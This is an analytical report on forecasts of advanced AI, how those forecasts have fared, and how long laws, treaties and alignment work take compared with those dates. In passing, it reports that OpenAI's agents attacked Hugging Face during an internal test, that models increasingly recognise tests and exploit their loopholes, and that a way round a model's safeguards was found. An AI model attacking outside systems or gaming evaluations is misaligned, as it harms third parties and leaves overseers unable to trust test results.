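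The news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that Cybernews used a looser definition: AI that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including work it was not trained for.

The earliest date comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts the Superhuman AI Researcher, the full automation of AI research. This milestone requires AI to master one profession rather than all of them.

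| Forecasters | When they answered | What has to happen | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey | December 2024 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | Even odds by 2042 |
| AI Impacts survey, other participants | December 2024 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | Even odds by 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | Most panellists agree that AGI exists | Median of 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
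| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Most panellists agree that AGI exists | Median of 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
| Cybernews poll | October 2026 | AGI exists | 22% say it already does; 24% expect it within two years |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI fully automates AI research | Likely during 2027 |

### How wording moves the date

An occupation consists of tasks, so the date when machines could do every occupation should be no later than the date when they could do every task. Yet the surveyed researchers put the date for tasks at 2042 and the date for occupations at 2098, 56 years later. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that the gap was about 69 years in the 2023 round. The survey's organisers can't fully explain it. Perhaps people imagine an exam question when they read "task" and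 a working plumber when they read "occupation". People could accurately cite the same survey to argue for or against urgency, depending on which date they chose.

The change between surveys is more informative than either date. The date by which researchers gave AI even odds of being able to do every task was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. However researchers interpret the question, their estimate moved 19 years earlier between 2016 and 2024.

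The LEAP date of 2050 is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median expert considered 80% likely. Someone who held both median views would give AGI only a 40% chance by 2050 and reach even odds in the late 2050s. The date also refers to when most panellists will agree that AGI exists, so a long argument over definitions would delay it even if the technology were ready.

An earlier LEAP question caused more confusion. The panel's figure of 23% for rapid AI progress by 2030 looked like the probability of such progress. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP*, a forum post about the panel, objected that the figure concerned only whether the rapid scenario would match reality better than the slow and moderate ones, and the institute agreed to correct this. The commenter also suspected that the figure wasn't a probability at all, because the question asked what share of panellists would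 choose each scenario in December 2030. On that reading, a panellist could answer 23% while being certain that the rapid scenario would not be the best match.

In the Cybernews poll, 26% of researchers said AI that improves itself with little human involvement already exists, and another 21% expected it within two years. The poll had so few respondents that the margin of error is about ten percentage points. Those who said it already exists can't have meant AI that builds its successors alone, because people at the leading companies still chose nearly all the research problems that autumn.

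### How one group's dates moved

Lifland's median forecast for a superhuman coder was 2030 when he and his colleagues published *AI 2027* in April 2025. By January 2026, his median for a similar milestone, the Automated Coder, was early 2032, while Kokotajlo's was late 2029. The Gentle Light reported that the authors had moved their forecast for autonomous coding to the early 2030s, which was true of Lifland but not of Kokotajlo. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) responded to such coverage in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, explaining that their views had changed gradually. They also switched their public model to show Kokotajlo's settings by default instead of Lifland's.

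In April the dates moved earlier again, and Lifland's median became mid-2030. The AI Futures Project gave several reasons, including faster growth in METR's time horizons. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, at 80% reliability, from three years to one year, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He estimated at the time that horizons were doubling every four months, and at that rate the lower requirement alone brings the date forward by about six months.

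The largest revision came in November, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. They all now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, and they give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Seven months earlier, Lifland had expected even automated coding, an easier milestone than a Superhuman AI Researcher, only in mid-2030.

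Forecasters ought to revise their dates when the evidence changes, but a model that gave what happened a probability of under 4% probably has something wrong with it, and its authors could not establish what. Their methods now give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it seems, because several of the methods depend on the same METR estimate, which Anthropic's redactions make hard to check. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that METR's Ajeya Cotra is alarmed but wants far more concrete evidence to be public.

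Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, was also surprised. According to Mowshowitz, he had expected AI to make progress only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast this year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that six years of progress would soon be compressed into two, a threefold speedup. Specialists in AI forecasting gave a median of 20% and superforecasters gave 8%. Only the top of METR's range for Anthropic, 1.3 to three times, reaches a threefold speedup.

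### Planning around the early dates

A legislator who has a law ready on the median date accepts a 50% chance of being late, which is high if the consequences can't be undone.

Many forecasters with late medians still give a serious chance to early dates. In the 2023 round of the researchers' survey, the median date for machines doing every task was 2047, but participants gave a 10% chance by 2027. In *My AI Opinions* on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander gives AI a 25% chance of being intelligent enough for 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. The table shows when work on a three-year response would have to begin.

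| Forecast | Early date | Even odds | Start, using the early date | Start, using even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' survey, 2023 | 2027 (10%) | 2047 | 2024 | 2044 |
| Astral Codex Ten | 2027 (25%) | 2034 | 2024 | 2031 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, if AGI comes before 2100 | 2039 (25%) | 2050 | 2036 | 2047 |

The researchers' median is 13 years later than Alexander's, but a cautious planner would have had to start in 2024 under either forecast. The LEAP experts disagree with both forecasts about the early years, whichever percentile is used.

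Plans also need to allow for late dates. In August Brendan Halstead, one of the AI Futures modellers, gave the Automated Coder a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035, leaving a 20% chance of a later date (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). Mowshowitz concludes that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it stops working when nothing decisive happens in 2027. An emergency halt that companies could sustain for only six months would fail the second test.

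### Forecasts of capability that have come due

*AI 2027* is unusually easy to check against events because its story includes so many numbers. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compares the pace of real events with the pace in the story. A pace of 100% means that events happen as fast as in the story, and 50% means that they take twice as long. In the story, leading AI companies reach valuations of $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, six months after publication, so the pace on that measure was about a third.

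| *AI 2027* prediction | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test | Mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| $18 billion in annualised revenue | End of 2025 | About $20 billion at OpenAI |
| China brings its AI projects together | Mid-2026 | No sign of it by August 2026 |
| Best Chinese models about six months behind | Mid-2026 | About seven months |
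| Largest AI company earns $38 billion a year | September 2026 | About $65 billion at Anthropic |

In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that AI was progressing at about 65% of the pace in AI 2027. With more data they raised the estimate to 75%, and in August the AI Futures Project gave a range of 70% to 90%. In the scenario, the committee votes on Agent-4 30 months after publication. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the equivalent moment would come after 40 months, in August 2028. At 65% it would come in February 2029, and at 90% in January 2028.

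The authors graded their own work, although they published the data and admitted several failures. They had also expected the leading company to be secure against criminal gangs and disgruntled employees by now, but concluded that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI meets that standard. Time horizons grew at 104% of the pace of a typical run of their 2025 model, but at only 66% of the pace on the graph they had published, which contained an error. The 66% figure is the fairer grade because readers saw that graph. Naam adds that the scenario greatly overestimates the length of real research tasks that AI can complete inside companies.

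Amodei's best-known dated forecast did worse. In March 2025 he predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, or by September 2025 at the latest. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks it as missed. Even at Anthropic, where engineers use Claude heavily, the share was just over 80% in May 2026 and passed 90% only later that year. The share there had been in the low single digits shortly before he made the prediction, so he was right that a very large change was coming, but it took around a year longer than he predicted.

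OpenAI set itself targets of building an automated research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In September it announced that it had met the first. This is plausible, because the next month its agents completed 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, while people still supplied nearly all the main ideas. But OpenAI chose the target, decided what "intern" meant and judged the result. A target is also weaker evidence than a forecast, because a company may set one to motivate its staff. The Gentle Light reports that Altman said OpenAI might miss the 2028 target. If the AI Futures Project is right about 2027, AI will reach something like that target early. Clark's 60% chance by the end of 2028 is roughly in line with the target.

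Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027 will also be tested within months. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave it around a 6% chance of coming true. Amodei's June 2026 essay already implied a later date, between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

Expert panels, by contrast, have mostly underestimated AI progress. In spring 2026, LEAP panellists predicted that the longest time horizon at 80% reliability would be between three and four hours by the end of the year. METR published a figure of three hours and six minutes on 8 May, before the survey had closed. Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of forecasts, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. In August 2025 he had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It scored 40% by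 the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed $100 billion by July.

Todd judges that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, that AI experts did somewhat better, and that company leaders were slightly too optimistic. He suggests that listeners should have taken a leader's forecast of six months to mean six to 18 months. Amodei's forecast about code fits the slow end of that range, at least at Anthropic.

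### Deadlines that have passed

A deadline for action is harder to check than a forecast, because it concerns what people ought to do. If the date passes without action, the speaker may have been wrong about the urgency, or people may have missed a chance they won't get again, and it can take years to tell which.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. A pause that began immediately would have lasted until at least September 2023. The leading companies did not pause, and no government imposed a moratorium. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced his own AI company that July.

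The world got through the period without a pause or a catastrophe, as critics can fairly say. The signatories had not predicted a catastrophe by any date, so its absence doesn't refute them. A better test is whether the delay made a pause harder. By late 2026 companies had committed hundreds of billions of dollars to further growth, which makes stopping far more expensive. But Amodei and Altman were by then asking for slower progress themselves, so the political chance of a pause had not disappeared in 2023 and may even have improved.

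In October 2024 Anthropic urged governments to act on AI policy within eighteen months, a period that ended in April 2026. Some American states passed laws on frontier AI in that time, but Congress did not. Whether governments met the deadline depends on how much action Anthropic had in mind.

Anthropic's later behaviour does not quite fit the claim. In January 2026, with three months left, Amodei recommended only limited rules while people gathered more evidence. In June, two months after the eighteen months had ended, he asked Congress for a binding law and described the moment as a window of opportunity. If a good law was still possible in June, April was not the last chance to pass one. In July, less than three months after the deadline, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The attack would support the deadline only if a law passed by April would probably have prevented it. A law that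 covered only the release of finished models would not have done so, because the attack began during an internal test.

Both deadlines would have been easier to judge if the people who set them had named something that would become impossible once the deadline passed. The call for international red lines by the end of 2026 has the same weakness.

Some warnings name a date for the harm itself and are still hard to check. Mother Jones quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, who said in November that he saw "a reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or somebody would overthrow the government. If neither happens by the end of spring 2027, that won't prove him wrong, because he didn't say either would probably happen. If he had given a number, people could at least check it together with his other forecasts over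 time, since events given a 10% chance should happen about one time in ten.

The AI Futures Project's modellers assume that companies and governments never deliberately slow AI down. If someone alarmed by the forecast imposes a slowdown, the predicted date will pass without the capability arriving, but that will not make the forecast wrong.

### What each side remembers

AI Forecast Ledger had logged 11 prominent forecasts by 4 September 2026 and settled five of them. The only one that had come true was that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Besides Amodei's, the misses were Hinton's forecast that AI would make radiologists obsolete, Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year.

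One success in five is weak evidence about AI forecasts in general, because the sample is tiny and the site chooses the loudest predictions, which tend to be the boldest. All five settled entries are also predictions that AI would achieve something, so they include no sceptic's failed prediction that it wouldn't. The grades are debatable too. Lifland and Kokotajlo judged their own prediction that AIs would "function more like employees" in 2025 to be fairly accurate, although it closely resembles the one the site marks against Altman.

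Sceptics have also been badly wrong, most clearly in mathematics. In the December 2024 survey, researchers' median date for AI solving a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, was about 2054, as Todd reports. LEAP experts were more optimistic, giving a median chance of 60% that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or help to, by 2040 (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). A quarter of the panel gave 30% or less, and another quarter 81% or more. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Todd had given that a 7% chance of happening by December 2027. When Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, predicted rapid progress of this kind in July 2025, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

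Todd's scorecard is better evidence than the ledger because the panel fixed many of its questions in advance, so nobody could pick them to suit the results. But the scorecard leans towards benchmarks and company revenue, where AI has done best. Todd agrees that the large effects on employment and economic output have not arrived, and most forecasters were right not to expect them yet.

Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, describes the same split. He thinks people who predicted that AI would improve very fast have clearly been right, and asks why those who predicted that it would transform the world are still waiting. Alexander allows for such a delay, giving only a 50% chance that AI will be doing half of knowledge-work jobs within ten years of being able to do 90% of them.

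That delay matters less for Kaplan's decision than for most uses of AI. A hospital has to buy an AI system, satisfy regulators and retrain its staff before it can put the system to use. An AI company that develops a model able to do research can start using it the same day, so critics who point to the slow spread of AI through the economy can't assume that AI companies will be slow to use it themselves.

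## How long laws, treaties and safety work take

Legislators, diplomats and safety researchers take much longer to respond to a new AI capability than a company takes to start using it. Several AI laws now have documented timelines, which give some basis for estimating the lead time.

### The EU's AI Act

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the European Union's AI Act in April 2021. The Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives August 2028 as the date when the last main rules start to apply, more than seven years after the proposal.

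| Step | Date | Time since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Political agreement | December 2023 | 2 years 8 months |
| Entry into force | August 2024 | 3 years 3 months |
| Bans on certain uses apply | February 2025 | 3 years 9 months |
| Rules for general-purpose models apply | August 2025 | 4 years 3 months |
| Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems apply | December 2027 | 6 years 7 months |
| Last main rules apply | August 2028 | 7 years 3 months |

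None of the Act's requirements applied on the day it entered into force (Future of Life Institute, 2024). The rules for general-purpose models, which are the relevant ones for frontier AI, began to apply 51 months after the Commission proposed the Act. At the old rate of one doubling every seven months, time horizons grow about 150-fold in that time. The proposal contained no specific rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT came out 19 months later, and legislators added such rules during the negotiations.

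Dates also slipped after the Act passed. The National Law Review reports that the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring, credit decisions and policing, were postponed from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. That added 16 months to a lead time of more than five years. The postponement did not affect the rules for general-purpose models because they had already applied for almost a year.

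The EU had to pass a new law to postpone a deadline in the AI Act. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the Commission published the proposal on 19 November 2025 and the law took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline. Amending the Act therefore took about eight months, compared with 39 months to create it. The amendment was probably faster largely because the institutions, definitions and procedures already existed, and because companies seldom fight a law that gives them more time.

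### American laws and the subtraction

American states have moved faster, with laws that require less. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027. Illinois passed a law in early 2026, but its annual independent audits don't start until 2028, according to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. Audits need trained auditors and a standard to audit against, so they take longer to introduce than a requirement to publish a document, which a company can meet within weeks.

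California's SB 53 took effect three months after it was signed, but 23 months after the introduction of a stricter bill, which the legislature passed in 2024 and Governor Newsom vetoed. None of these state laws would stop a company from letting AI build its successor.

The draft federal SAFE AI Act could. It would let a body in the US Commerce Department require AI companies to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, think this would in effect allow the government to ban fully automated AI research. They call time the draft's biggest problem, because most of its measures would not start for 18 months. Nobody knows how long Congress would take to pass it. Assuming 12 months:

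12 months to pass + 18 months to start = 30 months

If AI becomes able to build its successors at the end of 2028, the decision deadline was the middle of 2026, about five months before the bill's sponsors published an outline. If that happens at the end of 2030, the deadline is the middle of 2028. If the AI Futures Project is right that AI research will be fully automated in 2027, the deadline was no later than the middle of 2025. If Congress began work in December 2026, most of the rules would be in effect by about June 2029, and Clark gives a 60% chance that AI will have trained its own successor before then.

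The bill may take longer than twelve months to pass. Its sponsors were still asking experts for comments on the text in November, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). A new Congress begins in January 2027, and any bill the old one hasn't passed has to start again. Five senators had already proposed a federal AI safety office in December 2024, with 90 days to review a developer's safeguards, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill would establish an AI safety office in Commerce*. Two years later, Congress has passed no such law.

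If passage took 24 months instead of 12, the two deadlines would move to mid-2025 and mid-2027. But public alarm is much greater than in 2024, so the earlier failure may be a poor guide. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) identifies openings for bipartisan legislation but describes the timing as uncertain, because different parties will control Congress and the White House.

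With a 30-month lead time, lawmakers also have to write rules for models that nobody has seen. In November 2026, the longest time horizon METR had measured was 27 hours. If that doubled every seven months, it would reach about 530 hours (three work-months) 30 months later. If it doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach about 8,700 hours (more than four work-years). A law that named particular tests could be obsolete by the time it took effect. The SAFE AI Act partly avoids this problem by letting a regulator set the limits later.

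### A treaty that rivals can verify

A national law doesn't bind companies in other countries, and a treaty takes longer to make than a law. Anthropic cites the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as an example of a treaty that rivals managed to verify. Under it, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Formal talks opened in November 1981, broke down two years later and resumed in 1985. The two leaders signed the treaty in December 1987, and it entered into force in June 1988.

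That is six and a half years, whereas Anthropic mentions decades. The longer figure makes sense if it includes the time spent developing the earlier arms-control agreements, spy satellites and habits of negotiation that the two countries already had. The United States and China have much less of this for AI. Even at the pace of the missile talks alone, negotiators would have had to start by the middle of 2024 to have a treaty in force by the end of 2030.

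Inspectors under the missile treaty could count large objects, watch missiles being destroyed and check what left a factory. Anthropic argues that a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, and that its inputs have many other uses. The same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions, so inspectors who found a data centre would still need to know what its chips were doing. A company might refuse to show them for fear of losing trade secrets. The reward for cheating is unusually large, since whoever carries on in secret could take the lead.

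The countries would also have to agree on what starts a pause, what ends it and who rules on disputes before inspections could begin. A slowdown is harder to verify than a pause in one respect, because it is easier to check that something has stopped than that it is growing at half its previous rate.

Anthropic may overstate the difficulty of limiting the very largest training runs. Epoch AI estimated that a run 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's would need about 6 gigawatts, and a site that draws as much power as several large cities is hard to conceal. But in the *TasteVal* experiments, models made progress on AI research problems using one chip at a time. A treaty could therefore probably limit giant training runs sooner than it could stop automated research, which is what Kaplan's decision is about.

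### What shortens the lead time

A company can act voluntarily without waiting for a treaty or law. On 12 September 2026 Amodei promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators ongoing access, much like an employee's, so that they could check whether the company kept its safety commitments. On 15 October, 33 days later, Anthropic announced that staff from METR had this access. By late November METR had published findings from inside the company, and forecasters had changed the dates in their forecasts because of them. This is very fast compared with legislation, but the promise covers only Anthropic. Amodei wants governments to require the same of other companies, which would mean waiting for a law.

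Governments can also act within hours if they already have the legal power. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes an order, received at 5:21pm on 12 June 2026, that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using two of the company's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer rather than try to sort users by nationality. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, this was the government's first known use of export-control law against a particular frontier model.

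Acting this quickly had a drawback. Anthropic said that the letter gave no details of the security concern, and that the concern seemed to be a way round Fable 5's safeguards that exposed only minor software flaws. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but without a published reason outsiders couldn't judge who was right. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported that access to Fable 5 was back by 1 July. The order also controlled who could use a finished model, but it would not by itself have prevented Anthropic's American staff from using the same model to build the next one.

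New emergency powers would give this kind of action a clearer legal basis. Under the draft SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost as soon as the bill became law, so the lead time is only the time the bill takes to pass. But if the bill's testing rules and government evaluators arrive 18 months later, the Secretary would have no reliable way until then to tell which models are dangerous.

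Anthropic has offered lawmakers a draft with more checks. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that independent evaluators would have 72 hours after an assessment to tell the Commerce Department about an imminent danger, and the department would then ask a federal judge to suspend the model. Requiring a judge's approval makes an arbitrary order less likely but adds a step of unknown length. The draft would also forbid other parts of the government from suspending models, which removes some existing shortcuts.

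Preparation before a crisis can take years off the later stages. Amodei describes recent transparency laws and chip export controls partly as a way to make a fast reaction possible. Researchers have already written the full text of an international agreement to hold back superintelligence, which diplomats could use as a first draft. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* includes faster development of verification technology for countries that distrust each other. That is probably the most useful preparation for a treaty, because developing a way to inspect data centres takes longer than revising a text, which negotiators can do in weeks.

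The table uses the same two arrival dates throughout, and the 12 months for passing an American law remain an assumption.

| Response | Lead time | Deadline for arrival at the end of 2028 | Deadline for arrival at the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators at one willing company | 1 month | November 2028 | November 2030 |
| Emergency halting orders in a new US law | 12 months | End of 2027 | End of 2029 |
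| Most measures in the SAFE AI Act | 30 months | Mid-2026 | Mid-2028 |
| A law at the pace of the EU's general-purpose rules | 51 months | September 2024 | September 2026 |
| A treaty at the pace of the missile treaty | 78 months | Mid-2022 | Mid-2024 |

As of December 2026, only the first two responses can still be ready by the end of 2028. If advanced AI arrives in 2030, there is also time for the SAFE AI Act, but not for a law that takes as long as Europe's or a treaty that takes as long as the missile talks did.

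Legislators could shorten the 18 months by setting a tighter deadline for writing the rules. The AI Kill Switch Act, which would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems, would give the Department of Homeland Security 90 days. With 12 months for passage, that makes 15 months. But haste can leave gaps in a bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the sponsors introduced the act two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. The act covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. The attack began in a test of an unreleased model, so the act probably wouldn't have applied to it.

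### How much time alignment needs

A law can require a company to show that a model is safe, but somebody has to know how to show it. Legislators can't set the date by which researchers will have learned how, and estimates of how long that will take are much vaguer than estimates for legislation.

Amodei thinks an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk now but would have achieved little in 2023. Models then couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, and he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do both, so researchers can learn far more from each month of work.

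The AI Futures Project thinks a year or two of slowdown is much too little, and that "many years of slowdown are required" to make the risk very small (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Lifland doesn't expect that within a year or two researchers will know with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even if AI speeds up their work.

Amodei and Lifland disagree partly because they use different standards. Cutting a 20% risk of catastrophe to 5% would be a great reduction, but few people would call 5% very small, so both statements could be true. They also disagree about how hard the problem is and how much AI can help solve it. Neither gives a calculation. Amodei runs a company that would bear the cost of a long slowdown, and Lifland's group has argued for one, so neither figure should carry much weight as a measurement.

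The two figures also can't be subtracted from the arrival date the way a law's lead time can, because both describe extra time on top of whatever remains before the capability arrives. If one or two extra years are necessary, then at the current pace alignment work will finish one or two years late, whatever the arrival date. It is too late to start the work sooner, so the capability would have to arrive later.

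The later a slowdown begins, the more it must cut the pace of progress. Suppose the capability would otherwise arrive at the end of 2028. To delay it by one or two years, a slowdown that began at the end of 2026 would have to spread two years of progress over three or four, cutting the pace to between half and two-thirds of its current level. A slowdown that began a year later would have to spread one year of progress over two or three, cutting the pace to between a third and a half. If "many years" means a delay of five, even a slowdown that began at once would have to cut the pace to less than a third.

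The SAFE AI Act's main measures would start in about June 2029, too late to impose any of these slowdowns, so companies would have to slow down on their own or the government would have to use emergency powers. If only American companies slowed down and Chinese developers carried on at full speed, the Chinese developers could catch up before even a one-year slowdown ended, since their best models were about seven months behind in mid-2026. Lifland concludes that a slowdown of many years probably requires an international agreement. If so, the people who expect alignment to take the most time depend on an agreement, which is the slowest response to arrange.

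## Deciding early or waiting for evidence

Long lead times are a reason to begin early, but people who do so know less about the danger and may restrict something harmless or choose a remedy that doesn't work. If they wait, they will know more but may have fewer ways to respond.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, described this problem for technology in general. While a technology is new, people can change it easily, but they can't foresee which changes it needs. By the time the harm is obvious, "change has become expensive, difficult, and time-consuming" (quoted in Equitable Growth's *In-use and emerging technologies*).

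*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, explains why knowledge of a technology's effects comes late. A young technology is still changing, and many of its effects appear only after companies have built products with it and sold them widely. The EU, for example, wrote the first draft of its AI Act before ChatGPT was released. Control also gets harder over time because other technologies, businesses and habits come to depend on the new technology.

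Collingridge advised people to prefer decisions that they can reverse, correct and adapt. This helps in choosing between two laws, but less so once a technology itself can't be reversed. If AI systems built their own successors and people lost control of them, the mistake might be impossible to correct. Collingridge was also vague about what counts as early, so his dilemma can't be used to set a date for deciding.

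### Option value

Economists have a way to estimate the value of waiting. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area when nobody yet knows how much it will be worth if preserved. Waiting leaves a developer free to build later, whereas the area can't be restored once it is developed.

Suppose an owner is deciding whether to build, with an even chance of gaining 30 or losing 20. Building now gains 5 on average, which is better than not building at all. If the owner can first find out which outcome to expect, they will build only in the good case, for an average gain of 15. The difference of 10 is the option value, which is what someone gains by keeping a choice open until they know more. The owner should wait unless the delay would lose them more than 10.

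For AI, this favours delaying anything that people can't undo. A company can't recall a model once people have downloaded it, for example. But rules can be hard to undo too. A regulator acquires staff and a budget, and established companies may come to like rules that keep out new competitors. If legislators expect a law to last for decades even if it turns out badly, they have a reason to wait before passing it.

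### A worked example

Suppose a danger has a 20% chance of being real and would cause a loss of 100 if it is. A response costs 10 and prevents the loss completely. Acting now therefore costs 10, while never acting leads to an average loss of 20.

People could instead wait a year, which reveals whether the danger is real, and then pay for the response only if they need it. The risk is that a real danger strikes during that year, before anyone can act. If the chance of that is r, then:

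average cost of waiting = 0.2 × (100 × r + 10 × (1 − r)) = 2 + 18r

The loss from waiting rises from 2 when r is zero to 20, the same as never acting, when r is 100%. The loss from acting now is 10, so waiting is better only if 2 + 18r is less than 10, or r is below about 44%. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | Cost of acting now | Average cost of waiting | Waiting is better if r is below |
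|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 2 + 18r | 44% |
| The loss is 1,000 | 10 | 2 + 198r | 4% |
| The danger has a 50% chance of being real | 10 | 5 + 45r | 11% |
| The danger has a 5% chance of being real | 10 | 0.5 + 4.5r | Any value |
| The response costs 20 after a year | 10 | 4 + 16r | 38% |
| The year has only an even chance of revealing the answer | 10 | 6 + 18r | 22% |
| Lawmakers can repeal the response after a year, having spent only 2 | 3.6 | 2 + 18r | 9% |

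The size of the loss matters most in this table. If the loss is ten times as large, even a 4% chance of being too late justifies acting now. The last row supports Collingridge's advice. If the danger proves imaginary, lawmakers who can repeal the rule lose 2 instead of 10, so it makes sense for them to act much earlier. This assumes they can learn the truth while the rule is in force.

Waiting helps only if people learn something during the year. If they don't, they will still have to pay for the response at the end of it, and waiting will cost 10 + 18r, which is never less than the cost of acting now.

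The example also assumes that the response works, that one decision-maker controls it and that all the losses can be measured on a single scale. If the response prevented only half the loss, acting now would carry a loss of 20, the same as doing nothing, and waiting would be at least as good as either, whatever the value of r. A law that rival countries ignored might be such a response.

For a slow response, r covers a later year. A law that takes 30 months will take effect in mid-2029 if work on it begins in December 2026, or in mid-2030 if work begins a year later. Waiting can add losses only between those two dates, since earlier losses would happen either way.

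Two people can agree that a danger has a 20% chance of being real and still disagree about whether to act now, because one thinks acting late has a 10% chance of working and the other thinks it has an 80% chance. The Irish Times' *‘I told you so’ will be too late* (2026) supports a slowdown because the risks of AI are unknown, perhaps huge and hard to contain. If they are, the loss would be large and people couldn't prevent it by acting late.

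### Whether the evidence will come in time

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "evidence dilemma" for the choice between acting early and waiting for evidence. AI is improving quickly, while evidence about its risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that don't work, and those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to those risks. The report makes no policy recommendations.

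In 2025 several AI developers acted before the evidence was conclusive. They tested new models and couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons, so they released them with extra safeguards. That was a fairly easy decision because a company can remove a safeguard if it proves unnecessary.

The same writers report that reliable testing before release has become harder because models more often recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them. Collingridge expected people to learn more about a technology as it matured. If AI models increasingly behave differently under test, people may learn less from a year of waiting than they used to, which would strengthen the case for acting early.

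In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind researchers accept that precautions based on limited evidence are more likely to backfire, but they reject waiting for conclusive evidence when the harm would be severe. They defer work on some other risks until they know more about the capabilities involved, and they expect to foresee those risks in time, provided that safety research speeds up alongside AI. That expectation was easier to hold in April 2025, when METR was still reporting that the length of tasks AI could complete doubled every seven months.

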